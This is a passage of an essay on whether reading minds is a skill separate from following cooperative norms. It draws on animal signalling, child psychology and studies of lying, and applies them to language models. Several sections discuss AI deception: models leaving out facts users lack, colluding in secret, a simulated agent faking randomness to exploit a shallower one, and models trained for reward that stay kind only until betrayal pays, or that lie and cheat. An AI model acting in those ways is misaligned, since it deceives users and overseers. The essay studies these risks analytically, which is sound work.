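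Krebs and Dawkins gave the receiver a larger part in a second paper, *Animal signals* (1984). They called its skill "mind-reading", meaning only the ability to guess another animal's future behaviour (College of the Holy Cross, *Class Notes*). This requires no concept of belief. If a dog has to draw back its lips before it bites, other dogs that notice this can get away in time. But once they run at the sight of bared teeth, the first dog can drive them off without biting. Krebs and Dawkins wrote that a victim's attentiveness gives the manipulator "a key" to the victim's nervous system.

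The result may be an arms race. Noble's *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication* summarizes the prediction. Where interests conflict, signallers become more manipulative and receivers more sceptical, so signals take more and more effort to produce. Animals whose interests coincide can use signals that take little effort, which Krebs and Dawkins called "conspiratorial whispers". In *An evolutionary perspective on testimony and argumentation* (2001), Dan Sperber judged the 1978 position too extreme and the later one, which considers both sides, obviously correct.

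This is mainly an argument about what natural selection should favour, so it can't show how often animals manipulate one another. But it does separate skill at mindreading from the purpose the skill serves. In the theory, whether signals are honest or manipulative depends on whether the animals' interests coincide, and the receiver is attentive in both cases. A language model trains on text from both sides of a human version of this arms race, including fraudulent letters and advice on how to recognize them.

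### The dual-use argument about AI

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, a unit in its online curriculum, similarly describes theory of mind as dual-use, meaning that it can serve both helpful and harmful ends. Understanding what others want makes it easier to cooperate with them, and also to manipulate them. The same applies to two other abilities that support cooperation. The ability to make binding promises also allows an agent to make binding threats, and the ability to punish norm-breakers also allows extortion. Norms depend on some form of punishment, so even the ability to uphold them is dual-use, as when a gang enforces a norm against informing by punishing informers.

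*LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) describes how mindreading by language models could affect the people who use them. Someone who asks for help with a tax return may want an accountant, help with filling in the form, or an explanation of how taxes work. A model that infers which of these she wants will give a better answer, and it may leave out what she already knows. But such a model could also infer what she doesn't know, and leave out a fact that would have changed her mind. She would find this hard to notice, since everything in the answer could still be true.

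Mindreading can also help a model refuse harmful requests. In Street's example, a model that infers a user means to hurt someone might decline to say which knot is hardest to untie. A model without this ability would have to respond to that user as it would to a sailor who asked the same question.

Street is also concerned about chains of inference such as "I think that you think that I think". She cites simulations by de Weerd and colleagues in which agents that could follow longer chains did better in a negotiation game, up to chains of five mental states. Most people can't follow longer chains than that. An assistant that could would be valuable to its owner in a negotiation, but it would put people without one at a disadvantage. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) cites a study in which models already did better than people on chains of six.

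Nguyen also warns that models could infer private facts from ordinary conversation, exploit one another, or secretly collude. He suggests looking for ways to reduce the risks while keeping the useful abilities, such as "unlearning", which removes selected knowledge or abilities from a trained model. If the dual-use argument is right, this will be difficult, because a model uses the same inference about what a user doesn't know both to explain and to deceive, and removing that inference would damage both abilities. Developers would instead need to change how the model uses it.

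The Cooperative AI Foundation recommends "differential technology development", which means developing technologies that promote safety before those that increase risk. Its example is the timing of seat belts and fast cars. Mindreading is harder to sort this way, because the same advance may both promote safety and increase risk. The foundation's main warning is that if a system is misaligned, meaning it has the wrong aims, strong abilities to influence people would make it much more dangerous. This shows why an AI's aims matter, but not what aims a model trained on human text will have.

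### Selling a faulty car

A simple sale shows how one prediction can serve opposite aims. A man is selling a car he knows is faulty. It is worth $3,000 to him and $2,000 to the buyer, though it would be worth $10,000 to her if it were sound. The price is $6,000, and she thinks there is an 80% chance the car is sound. She expects it to be worth 0.8 × $10,000 + 0.2 × $2,000 = $8,400 to her, so she will buy it if he says nothing. If he tells her about the fault, there will be no sale, even at a lower price, because the car is worth less to her than to him.

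If the seller stays silent about the fault, he gains 3 and the buyer loses 4. If he tells her, neither gains or loses anything. If he gives her gains and losses a weight *w* compared with his own, silence is worth 3 − 4*w* to him and disclosure is worth 0, so he will tell her if *w* is greater than 0.75. Whatever *w* is, he predicts that she will buy if he says nothing and walk away if he tells her. Even a very considerate seller needs this prediction, because otherwise he might assume that she already knows about the fault and has accepted it.

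Now suppose there is a 50% chance that she will find out that he knew, and that he would then lose future trade worth 10. His expected loss from silence is 5, more than the 3 he would gain, so even a completely selfish seller will tell her. The table compares three sellers, and disclosure is worth 0 to each of them.

| Weight given to the buyer (*w*) | Value of silence if she can never find out | Value of silence with a 50% risk of discovery |
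|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, so he stays silent | −2, so he tells her |
| 0.5 | 1, so he stays silent | −4, so he tells her |
| 0.9 | −0.6, so he tells her | −5.6, so he tells her |

In a small town where word gets around, all three sellers would look equally honest. Only a sale in which the seller knew the buyer could never find out would distinguish the third from the other two. A seller who suspected a test would have the usual selfish reason to be honest.

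The weight *w* measures concern for the buyer, which is not quite the same as commitment to a norm. A seller who cares nothing for her might still tell her about the fault because he thinks sellers must. If his reluctance to break this rule outweighs the 3 he would gain, he will disclose the fault even when she could never find out. His prediction of what she will do is again the same.

### Manipulating an agent that reasons less deeply

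In the car sale, the buyer is at a disadvantage because she lacks a fact. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, study agents who are at a disadvantage because they reason less deeply about others. Their agents choose actions by estimating how the other agent will respond:

expected payoff of an action = Σ P(response | action) × payoff(action, response)

The sum runs over all the responses the other agent might make. Mindreading supplies the probabilities, and the agent's aims supply the payoffs.

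The agents differ in how deeply they model each other. An agent at level −1 only reacts to what happens. An agent at level 0 assumes it is dealing with a level −1 agent and tries to infer which type. An agent at level 1 models a level 0 agent, including what that agent believes. In this framework, no agent can correctly model one that reasons more deeply, because the shallower agent would need to represent a mind that already contains a complete model of the shallower agent's mind.

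Alon and colleagues had their agents play a 12-round game. In each round, a sender received one unit of money and offered part of it to a receiver. If the receiver refused, neither got anything. The level-0 receiver expected either a self-interested sender or one that made offers at random. A self-interested sender starts low and can be pushed into offering more, so the receiver did well to refuse its early offers. Refusal doesn't change a random sender's offers, so the receiver did best to accept them all.

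A sender at level 1 could work all this out, so it pretended to be random. It opened with a fairly generous offer, which a self-interested sender would be very unlikely to make. Once the receiver decided the offers were random, the sender cut them sharply, and the receiver still accepted them because a random sender might offer anything. On average, the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on how much the sender insisted on keeping for itself.

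Alon and colleagues count this as deception because it meets four conditions:

- The policy pays the deceiver at least as well as any alternative.
- It makes the victim favour a false belief about the deceiver.
- The belief leads the victim to act against its own interests.
- The deceiver reasons more deeply than the victim, which keeps the victim from seeing through the trick.

The deeper model doesn't force the agent to deceive. Alon and colleagues note that when two agents share a goal, influencing the other often means revealing something it doesn't know, since there is no reason to hide it. The same ability to foresee a response therefore leads to openness in one game and deception in another. This is the clearest support for the view that mindreading is a tool, though the simulations were bound to give this result because the agents' designers specified predictions and payoffs separately.

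The receiver's helplessness also depends on the design, because its short list of possible senders did not include someone pretending to be random. People can suspect a trick without knowing what it is, and Alon and colleagues give their receiver a version of this ability.

### A defence that does not require understanding the trick

The improved receiver checks whether the sender behaves like any type it knows. To check the pattern of offers, it simulates 200 sequences of offers for each type and compresses them with gzip, a file-compression program. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones, so a long run of low offers shrinks too much to be random. The receiver also compares what it has earned with what it should have earned from each type of sender. If no known type passes both checks, the receiver rejects every later offer.

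This hurts the receiver too, but a sender that reasons more deeply can foresee it and so has a reason to be less greedy. The defence narrowed the gap between the two agents' earnings but did not end the deception. The sender often still posed as random, varying its offers just enough to pass the checks. Stricter checks left it less room to deceive, but also made the receiver mistake truly random senders for impostors and lose money by refusing them. Against one of the deceptive senders, some settings cut the receiver's reward by more than half.

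The threat also has to be credible. Someone who suspects an online seller can buy elsewhere, but an employee who suspects her only possible employer may not be able to afford to leave, and an employer who can read her mind will know this.

### Whether better mindreading favours defence

A more hopeful suggestion is that better mindreading by AI systems would help defenders more than attackers. Recognizing hostile intentions may only require noticing a pattern, whereas manipulating someone requires keeping up a deception and adapting it to the victim's responses.

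Alon and colleagues' results support part of this suggestion, since their receiver resisted a trick it could not understand. Alon and colleagues compare the receiver to ants that cannot tell a parasite from another ant by its looks but could notice that it feasts instead of working. But the receiver protected itself with statistics and a threat, not with deeper mindreading. If attacker and defender both moved up one level of mindreading, the attacker would still be one level ahead, so better mindreading would help defenders in this model only if they caught up.

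Recognizing hostile intentions is also harder when most people are honest. Suppose that one seller in 100 is a cheat, and that a buyer's AI assistant flags 90% of cheats but also 5% of honest sellers. Out of 10,000 sellers, it will flag 90 cheats and 495 honest people, so about 85% of the sellers it flags will be honest. The buyer can set a higher threshold for flagging sellers, but the assistant will then miss more cheats.

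More mindreading doesn't always make these judgements more accurate, either. Alon (2026), in *Theory-of-Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, reports evidence that excessive theory of mind leads to something like paranoia, in which an agent reads too much into what others do. Krebs and Dawkins also pointed out that a manipulator can exploit the attention others pay to signals. For example, a car buyer who prides herself on reading faces may trust a seller who has practised looking honest. She would be safer taking the car to a mechanic, who can inspect it without having to read anyone's mind.

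Unlike the simulated receiver, defenders can warn each other. Once one buyer has recognized a trick, thousands can learn about it. But an attacker can target the most trusting people and needs to fool only a few of them, and AI makes it easy to try many. A general advantage for defence is therefore only a conjecture. It is more plausible where people can check facts and share warnings than where each person has to judge a stranger alone.

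### Whether skill and purpose separate in a trained model

The strongest reason to doubt that mindreading is only a tool is that the arguments for this view may not be enough to support it. In the car sale, the prediction and the weight *w* have separate symbols in the calculation, so either can change without affecting the other. A language model has no such labelled parts. It learns from the same text to predict what people believe, what they do as a result and how others judge them for it.

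In human text, mindreading and cooperative norms often appear together. When a character in a novel realizes that a buyer doesn't know about a fault, the next few sentences are often about whether he should tell her. A model trained on many such passages might learn to connect noticing someone's ignorance with correcting it. Even if the two are separable in principle, as an accent is from a language, the model might still learn both.

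A base model has to predict swindlers as well as honest speakers, so it can't have learned a fixed connection between noticing that someone doesn't know something and telling them. At most, it has learned that the connection depends on who is speaking. This favours the tool view for base models. The view may not hold after post-training makes a model speak mostly as one character, because that character's habits might include both reading people well and telling them the truth.

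Vividly imagining a buyer's dismay when the car breaks down may also lead someone to care about her, which would raise *w*. Street distinguishes understanding how another person feels from feeling it oneself, and a swindler can understand the dismay without feeling it. The tool view requires that understanding a feeling doesn't reliably lead to sharing it. Whether it does in people is a question for psychology, but for a language model it may be enough to ask whether predicting someone's distress changes how the model then treats that person.

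Correlations between skill and behaviour will not easily settle these questions, because skill can affect behaviour even if the tool view is true. A seller who never notices that the buyer is ignorant can neither exploit her nor warn her. If he learns to notice, a selfish seller will become more deceitful and a considerate one more helpful, though neither has changed what he wants. A better test would be to train a model to predict people more accurately, then check how it behaves when it can see that a lie would benefit it and believes no one will find out. If the training changed its choices even where it had predicted people correctly before, skill and purpose would not be fully separate.

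## The view that the skill and the norms are learned separately

Cecilia Heyes thinks that children learn mindreading much as they learn to read print, but she explains separately how they learn norms. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), she argues that young children follow norms, and press others to follow them, before they can think about norms at all. They later use mindreading, among other skills, to develop explicit thinking about rules. If she is right, mindreading helps people understand norms but doesn't by itself make them want to obey.

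### Compliance, enforcement and commentary

Heyes divides normative behaviour into three kinds. Compliance is doing what the group approves of and avoiding what it forbids. Enforcement is reacting positively to others when they comply and negatively when they don't. Commentary is saying what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. In a library, a girl complies by whispering, enforces by frowning at a boy who shouts, and comments by saying "You have to be quiet in here."

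Earlier researchers defined norms as rules. Heyes prefers to start from behaviour because it is unclear what a rule is when nobody has spoken it or written it down. If a rule is a sentence in the head, the definition already assumes how minds handle norms. On her definition, a person or an animal can comply with norms and enforce them without representing any rule, and only commenting on norms requires language. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* (2022), her reply to commentators, she imagines vervet monkeys that reward newcomers for eating what the group eats. If the newcomers changed their diet as a result, this would count as normative behaviour.

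### Learning to comply without knowing the rule

On Heyes's account, a toddler learns to give things to people the same way she learns to reach for things, through reward. Reaching often gets her a toy, and giving often gets her a hug. She can also learn by watching another child get a hug for handing over a toy, but this affects her only because she has had similar rewards herself.

Ordinary learning can produce good behaviour that no longer depends on a reward. Heyes's example is a Victorian child who had to stand whenever an adult came into the room. At first she stood because it earned her attention and smiles. After many repetitions, she might stand by reflex, or standing up might come to feel pleasant because smiles had so often followed it. She would then stand even if she expected nothing for it. This is still some way from norm commitment, since she gives up very little by standing.

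Young children may enforce norms in an even simpler way. People and other animals tend to like what is familiar and dislike surprises, and in most groups the approved behaviour is also the common behaviour. A child is therefore friendlier to someone who acts in the usual way than to someone who does something odd. Her reactions reward compliance and punish breaches, although she doesn't intend this and has no idea of a norm.

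Some experiments seem to show that toddlers understand more than this. An adult moves an object in a certain way in front of a child, and a puppet then moves it differently. Children aged 18 months to three years often put the object where the adult had put it, or say "No!" or "Must go in there!" Heyes points out that the children have seen one person move the object that way once, with no sign that anyone else does it or approves of it. Perhaps the puppet merely surprised them, and they have learned that words like "must" make people stop.

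She suggests rewarding children beforehand for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If their protests come from reward and familiarity, they should then protest when the puppet copies the adult. If their protests come from grasping a rule, the rewards should make little difference. Nobody had run this experiment when she wrote.

Studies of adults provide better evidence. When people judge faces or music and then hear what others thought, agreement activates the brain's reward system, and disagreement activates areas that process punishment. However, these studies concern what is popular, not what people ought to do, which is the subject of norms. Heyes answers that people don't distinguish between the two. In one study, children aged four to 13 heard that members of a group commonly listened to a certain kind of music. They disapproved of a member who listened to something else, giving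 reasons such as "that's not allowed."

### The starter kit

A child can learn from smiles and frowns only if they matter to the child. Heyes thinks genes supply this sensitivity to social rewards as part of a "starter kit". The kit also includes tolerance of company and attention to faces and voices, which make children teachable, and a greater general capacity to learn and remember than other primates have.

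The evidence for attention is the most direct, because it comes from newborns, who have had little chance to learn. Heyes describes experiments in which newborns turned their heads to follow a face-like triangle of dark blobs for longer than they followed the same triangle upside down. They also sucked harder to hear speech than to hear synthetic sounds of similar pitch.

The evidence for tolerance is less direct. Human skulls have become more feminine in shape over the last 200,000 years, and studies of domesticated animals suggest that such changes accompany a fall in aggression, but skull shape is weak evidence of how much people enjoyed company.

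Nothing in the starter kit is specific to norms, let alone good norms. A child who enjoys approval will learn whatever behavior earns it, which could include stealing if the child's family approves of theft.

### Where mindreading comes in

A child starts to think explicitly about norms when she represents what other people expect as well as what they do. At first she shares her toys because people smile when she does. Later she realizes that they smile because they expected her to share. This requires mindreading if she thinks of the expectation as something in their heads. But she may instead think of it as part of a situation, as in "shoes come off in this house", which doesn't require thinking about anyone's mind.

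Heyes thinks people everywhere use both methods, but the proportions vary between cultures. On Nguna, an island in Vanuatu, 38% of children aged 12 to 14 failed a classic false-belief test that American children typically pass at four or five. Japanese children who take the test are more likely than European and North American children to explain a character's actions by rules and circumstances. A society can evidently maintain its norms without talking much about minds, which would be hard to explain if mindreading and norms were a single skill.

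Commentary drives this later learning. Children whose parents use more modal verbs, such as "must" and "should", also use more of them. Six-year-olds usually can't work out the moral of a story, but they can when they have to explain the story to an adult. Among children aged 10 to 15, the quality of conversations with parents and friends predicted how their moral reasoning developed. The most useful conversations drew out the child's opinion and dealt with moral conflicts she had faced. The findings about parents could partly reflect shared genes, but the story experiment is harder to explain that way.

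Explicit thought also changes how children feel about norms. A girl who has learned to help may feel uneasy when she doesn't, without knowing why. Once she understands that people expect help, she can recognize the unease as guilt. Guilt is a punishment she feels even when nobody else notices the breach, so her compliance depends less on other people.

Heyes thinks that a child who could read minds and reason, but had never learned to comply or enforce, would probably not develop the normative thinking typical of her culture. Other people's expectations would explain little of what happened in her own life. Even in ordinary adults, explicit norms often have little influence on behaviour. Heyes remarks, for example, that moral philosophers are no more likely than other people to be good.

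### An innate motive to obey

Heyes mainly criticizes a theory that Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich published in 2006. According to the theory, as she summarizes it, humans have two innate mechanisms that deal only with norms. The first uses people's behaviour to identify norms and infer what they require. The second stores those norms, detects breaches, and motivates people to comply and to punish breaches. Children therefore have to learn what their group's norms are, but their motivation to follow and enforce them is innate.

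Sripada and Stich pointed out that all societies have norms, that norms matter greatly to human life, and that children respond to them early and without needing lessons in punishment. They also argued that people follow norms for their own sake. Diners tip in restaurants they will never visit again. In anonymous games played only once, people give away more money than they have to, and some pay to punish players who contribute nothing. If these people expect no benefit, they show norm commitment.

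Heyes accepts that people often follow norms for their own sake, but doesn't think this requires a special mechanism, since ordinary learning could lead the Victorian child to enjoy standing. Players who pay to punish others may also want to impress the experimenter, who is always watching. Outside the laboratory, people seldom pay to punish an offence against someone else when nobody is looking.

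Heyes also replies that different societies may have found similar solutions to the same problems of cooperation, and that reading is important too, though nobody thinks it is innate. She adds that children learn a great deal from casual remarks, such as what parents say about who deserves help while looking at a picture book with them. These replies show that the evidence doesn't establish an innate motive, but they don't rule one out. Heyes says she aims to get the theories tested against each other.

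The right training might be enough to make a machine care about norms if ordinary learning from reward can produce that concern. But if caring about norms takes a mechanism that evolved for the purpose, the machine would need some equivalent of it.

### Replies to Heyes

Evan Westra and Kristin Andrews agreed with much of Heyes's criticism but doubted that her own account avoided rules. They asked what compliance could be, if not compliance with a rule. Heyes answered that compliance is whatever behaviour other people's reactions maintain, and that observers can describe such behaviour with a rule even if nobody has the rule in mind.

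In *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* (2022), Westra and Andrews question whether norms depend on any single kind of psychological process. They think the processes probably differ from norm to norm and from person to person. One driver may stop at a red light out of habit, and another because she fears a fine. If the same is true of language models, a model might be committed to one norm and only comply with another, and we would learn little about its fairness from testing its honesty.

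Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy (2023) also accept many of Heyes's criticisms, but they think her alternative credits children with too little. They favour the view that humans inherit a capacity for sharing goals and attention that is not specific to norms. This resembles Moll and Tomasello's view that human social skills grew out of cooperation. Heyes objects that its supporters seldom design experiments in which a rival theory predicts a different result.

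Two other commentators, Birch and Theriault, complained that she says far too little about feelings, such as the sense of pressure to follow a norm. She agreed. The gap is serious for anyone who wants to know whether a system without feelings could be committed to a norm.

William Brady and Molly Crockett built on Heyes's theory instead. If people learn how to think about norms, and not only which norms to follow, then a new technology could change that thinking within a generation. *Norm Psychology in the Digital Age* (2024) argues that social media is changing it. According to Heyes, Brady and Crockett point to hidden incentives, the speed at which posts spread, and "context collapse", in which remarks meant for one audience reach many others. If they are right, a language model trained on social media posts would be learning from people whose habits of judging each other had already changed.

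### What text leaves out

Heyes's model is about children, so applying it to language models is an inference. Text is full of commentary on norms, including laws, sermons, advice columns and quarrels about who was in the wrong. A language model that learns to predict it should become good at stating norms, and should also acquire much of the mindreading and reasoning that children use to think explicitly about norms. But pretraining doesn't give it a liking for approval or a history of hugs and scoldings, so in this respect it resembles a child who can read minds and reason but has never learned to comply with norms.

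Text also includes examples of people following norms and enforcing them, such as a story in which a boy shares his sweets and his friends thank him. According to Heyes, however, watching someone else earn a reward affects a child because the child has had similar rewards; a base model has had no such rewards. Surprise makes a child uncomfortable and less friendly to whoever caused it. The equivalent in pretraining is the larger adjustment that follows an unexpected word, and it only changes the model's later predictions.

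Heyes acknowledges that her theory still needs an account of how exposure to normative language promotes normative thought. Without one, it is hard to rule out that an enormous amount of commentary could make up for some of what is missing.

### Whether ratings can replace an upbringing

Post-training on human ratings could supply some of the missing history, because the ratings give the model feedback on its own behaviour. The model, like a young child, can learn from this feedback without knowing a rule. It also doesn't need a starter kit that makes it care about approval, because the training procedure ensures that approval changes its behaviour whether or not it cares. After training, the model continues to behave in the preferred way without further rewards, as the Victorian child does when he or she keeps standing up.

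But raters can only reward what they notice. If they can't tell a confident false answer from a true one, they will reward both. Parents make the same mistake, but they live with the child and may later discover that she lied, whereas a rater usually sees a single conversation. A child's liking for approval also keeps shaping her for life, while ratings no longer change a model after training ends.

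A model may also learn only narrow lessons from ratings. Heyes cites research on people who had experienced institutions that effectively punish those who give too little. These people gave more in economic games, but they were no more likely than others to punish players who gave little. If they had come to believe that giving is right, we would expect them to punish more too. Similarly, ratings might make a model honest in the kinds of conversation that raters see without giving it a general standard of honesty.

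### Byrnes's argument from innate drives

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of possible future AI systems that learn as brains do, thinks knowledge about people can't supply a motive to treat them well. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he imagines an observer who sees a man called Ahmed in a queue and learns that he wants ice cream, that he will get it in a few minutes, and that nobody minds. This gives her a reason to join the queue only if she already wants ice cream. Learning what Ahmed feels doesn't give her a motive to treat him well either, since hunters and soldiers also work out what their targets are thinking. Most people pick up norms by watching others, but Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives.

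*6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) discusses one of these drives, which Byrnes calls "Approval Reward". A person feels good when someone she is dealing with thinks well of her. She also feels good when she only imagines someone's approval, so she can take pride in following a norm when she is alone. Byrnes doesn't think ordinary rewards would have this effect. If an engineer secretly pressed a reward button whenever he noticed a robot following the rules, the robot would come to want him to notice it following them.

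The example of the Victorian child suggests otherwise, since she learns from ordinary rewards yet comes to enjoy the behaviour itself. Both outcomes seem possible, and which one occurs may depend on how well the learner can tell when someone is watching. A child often gets this wrong, so behaving well all the time is safer for her. A more capable learner would get it wrong less often, which favours Byrnes's view.

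Byrnes is less certain whether the human drive would keep a very powerful AI honest. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he writes that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. An AI that could lie with no chance of being caught might not imagine this. But people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, neither of whom could catch them in the ordinary way.

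Byrnes's argument applies mainly to AI systems that get their abilities from reward. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he accepts that systems which learn by imitating people are not ruthless by default. He reasons that a person can predict what somebody will say without saying it, but a language model produces text by the same process that it uses to predict text. After training on kind behaviour, it will therefore produce kind behaviour without needing a motive to imitate. Kindness in human writing is seldom the first step in a ruthless plan, so the same should be true of the kindness a model imitates. The writers' social drives would then shape the model's behaviour, even though the model has no such drives itself.

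Imitation alone doesn't determine which people a model will resemble, and raters may not reliably tell the difference. Suppose that 60% of a base model's behaviour is rude or incoherent, 36% is kind and would stay kind, and 4% is kind only until betrayal would be to the model's advantage. If raters eliminate the first group but can't tell the other two apart, the shares become 90% and 10%. The model seems far better, but the ratio between the two kinds of kindness is still nine to one. Byrnes expects that rewarding models for finishing tasks will make this ratio worse, because cheating can help a model finish. He bases this on general reasoning and on users' reports that newer models lied and cheated more.

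Byrnes thinks post-training mostly selects among patterns a model learned in pretraining. As an illustration, he guesses that a model's chance of correctly answering a hard mathematical problem might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 10⁻³ after pretraining, 10⁻² after training on ratings, and 0.3 after training with rewards for correct answers. Pretraining would then account for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in the improvement. But raising a model's chance of telling the truth from 50% to 100% takes only a factor of two, so even a modest amount of post-training could determine whether people can trust it.

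One reader of Byrnes's 2026 essay objected that rewards play a growing part in training, and that a model might learn to pursue goals effectively while keeping the human-like aims it had acquired by imitation. Byrnes replied that the influence of human text would fade if a system spent long enough learning from what worked.

### What each position predicts

The tool view and Heyes's model both allow a skilled mindreader to have no wish to cooperate. On the tool view, any training that gives the learner cooperative aims is enough to change this, while on Heyes's model the learner needs both knowledge of the norms and a history of reward and correction. The table extends all three positions to language models, partly by inference.

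| | Learned together | A tool for any purpose | Learned separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Skilled but uncooperative people** | Rare, and worse at reading people whose norms they don't share | Common wherever cheating pays | Found where social motives or upbringing have failed, even if mindreading is intact |
| **Base models** | Good prediction of people brings some pull towards their norms | Predict honest people and swindlers equally well and favour neither | Much better at stating norms than at following them |
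| **Models' use of mindreading** | Noticing a false belief tends to prompt a correction | Serves whatever aim the model has at the time | Depends on which uses training has rewarded |
| **Effect of post-training** | Skill and conduct tend to change together | Conduct can change in either direction while skill stays the same | Compliance improves most in situations like those in training, and commitment may not follow |

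## Whether people who read minds well also cooperate

Most people learn mindreading and norms from the same parents, siblings and friends. If learning one meant learning the other, good mindreaders should treat others better than poor mindreaders, and few people should understand others well but have little regard for norms. Psychologists have gathered evidence on both predictions by comparing children's test scores, teaching mindreading to some children but not others, studying bullies and offenders, and changing the situations people face.

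### Helping and lying

Prosocial behaviour is behaviour that benefits other people, such as helping, sharing and comforting. *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood* (Imuta, Henry and colleagues, 2016) pooled 76 studies of 6,432 children aged two to 12. Children who did better on mindreading tests also behaved more prosocially, with a correlation of *r* = 0.19. *Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) pooled 81 studies of 7,826 children aged two to 14 from 14 cultures. Children who were better at mindreading also lied more or lied more skilfully, with a correlation of *r* = 0.23.

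Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two measures have no linear relationship. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other, which is 3.6% for helping and 5.3% for lying. If mindreading had nothing to do with helping, 50 of every 100 children in the better half at mindreading would also be in the more helpful half. With a correlation of 0.19, the number is about 56 if both scores follow a bell curve. For lying, it is about 57. Knowing that a child reads minds well therefore does very little to predict whether she will help or lie.

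The true relationships may be somewhat stronger, because tests of young children contain a lot of random error, which weakens correlations. If the mindreading test and the measure of helping each had a reliability of 0.6, where 1 means no random error, an observed correlation of 0.19 would correspond to a true one of 0.19 / √(0.6 × 0.6), or about 0.32. Mindreading and helping would then share about 10% of their variation. But part of the correlation may come from verbal ability rather than mindreading. A child who is good with words will find it easier to follow a story about beliefs, to comfort a friend and to make up an excuse.

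Mindreading skill goes with both helping and lying, which suggests that it can serve any purpose, though some lies are cooperative, such as white lies told to be kind. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, point out that Lee and Imuta found mindreading to be linked about as strongly to lies that benefit others as to antisocial ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*, let 109 children aged three to five lie in a hiding game to win something for another person. This lying was also related to how well the children understood false beliefs.

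The link between mindreading and antisocial lies is some evidence against the view that children learn mindreading and honesty together. If they did, we would expect good mindreaders to tell fewer selfish lies. However, some of the poor mindreaders in these studies may have told the truth only because they didn't know how to mislead anyone.

Cheating shows a different pattern. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* describes a study by O'Connor and Evans in which preschoolers with higher mindreading scores were less likely to cheat in a guessing game. But many studies of such games find that good mindreaders are more willing to lie and lie more convincingly. The same skill may therefore go with less cheating but more lying. A child who can imagine an adult's disapproval has a reason to avoid cheating, and also to deny it if she does cheat.

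It is also unclear whether understanding minds leads to lying or the reverse. *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart, starting when they were nearly four. Children lied more later if they had already understood that people want different things and know only what they have had a chance to find out. Their understanding of false beliefs did not predict later lying. Lying also predicted a better grasp of how beliefs affect emotions. Perhaps children learn about minds partly by lying, since a failed lie shows a child what her mother already knew.

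### Teaching mindreading to children

Experiments can separate cause from effect better than test scores can. In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015), Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues taught mindreading to three-year-olds who did not yet deceive. To find these children, the researchers had each child hide a candy under one of two cups while an experimenter's eyes were closed, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*. The experimenter then asked where the candy was and looked wherever the child pointed, so the child could win it only by pointing to the empty cup. A child who won ten candies would get a favourite sticker. The researchers selected 42 children who had pointed to the cup with the candy in all ten rounds.

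These children were randomly assigned either to learn about minds or to do exercises about quantities and physical things, in six sessions held every other day. In one lesson about minds, children guessed what was in a pencil box, saw that it held something else, and then had to say what another person would expect to find in it. Afterwards, the children who had learned about minds deceived the experimenter more often than the others, and the difference lasted for more than a month. This is good evidence that mindreading helps cause deception, though 42 children are too few to measure the effect precisely.

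The result does not show that the lessons made the children care less about honesty. According to Gao and colleagues, Ding's team tested the children on six consecutive days after the training, and both groups deceived more over time, though the trained children still deceived more than the others. The other children apparently learned to deceive by playing the game. Many of them had probably pointed to the right cup at first because they had not thought of pointing to the wrong one.

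Pointing to the empty cup may not break a norm, since the aim of many hiding games is to mislead the other player. PsyPost (undated) describes a similar game in which researchers told some children aged three to six that they were allowed to deceive. These children deceived less, although the researchers had expected permission to relieve their guilt and lead to more lies. The children may have seen deception as part of the game until an adult mentioned permission, which reminded them that deceiving people is usually wrong.

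Gao and colleagues tested whether lessons in mindreading make older children more likely to tell white lies. They gave nine- and ten-year-olds in Shaoxing, China, a disappointing present and asked whether they liked it. They chose 66 children who had admitted their disappointment and randomly assigned 32 to four weekly lessons in mindreading. These children read stories about a misunderstanding, an attempt at persuasion, a double bluff and a joke, and discussed what each character thought. The other 34 read and discussed stories about physical events. Two weeks after the lessons, the children taught mindreading were more likely than the others to say they liked a disappointing present. Six months later, the difference had disappeared.

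Better mindreading helped children win candy in Ding's experiment and spare somebody's feelings in Gao's. Similar lessons thus served both selfish and polite purposes, depending on the situation, much as the tool view predicts. But the older children's teacher also asked what a character could do or say to change another character's mind, so these children were practising how to influence people as well as how to infer their beliefs.

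Other experiments suggest that the content of the lessons matters. Gao and colleagues cite a study by Thiede and colleagues in which training increased children's empathy but did not lead them to tell more white lies. In *"Let's Talk about Emotions!"* (Ornaghi and colleagues, 2015), preschoolers who talked with an adult about emotions gained more in "prosocial orientation" than a comparison group. It is hard to say whether better mindreading was responsible, because talk about why a character is sad easily leads to talk about what somebody ought to do for her, and children could learn how to treat others directly from that.

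Mindreading can also protect children. *Theory-of-mind training improves children's resistance to being lured away by strangers* (2026) tested lessons of this kind, with 121 children in its first experiment. A child who understands that a friendly man may want something he isn't mentioning is better able to refuse him. Most parents would welcome this use of mindreading, as they would the white lie, and it depends on the same insight as deceiving the experimenter about the candy.

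Short lessons clearly improve mindreading. A meta-analysis that Gao and colleagues cite found an average gain of about three quarters of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much scores vary. But all the children in these experiments had been thanked and scolded at home for years, and still were during the weeks of lessons. The experiments therefore show that researchers can improve mindreading without first increasing concern for norms, but not how a child would behave if she had learned only mindreading.

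### Skilled bullies and Machiavellians

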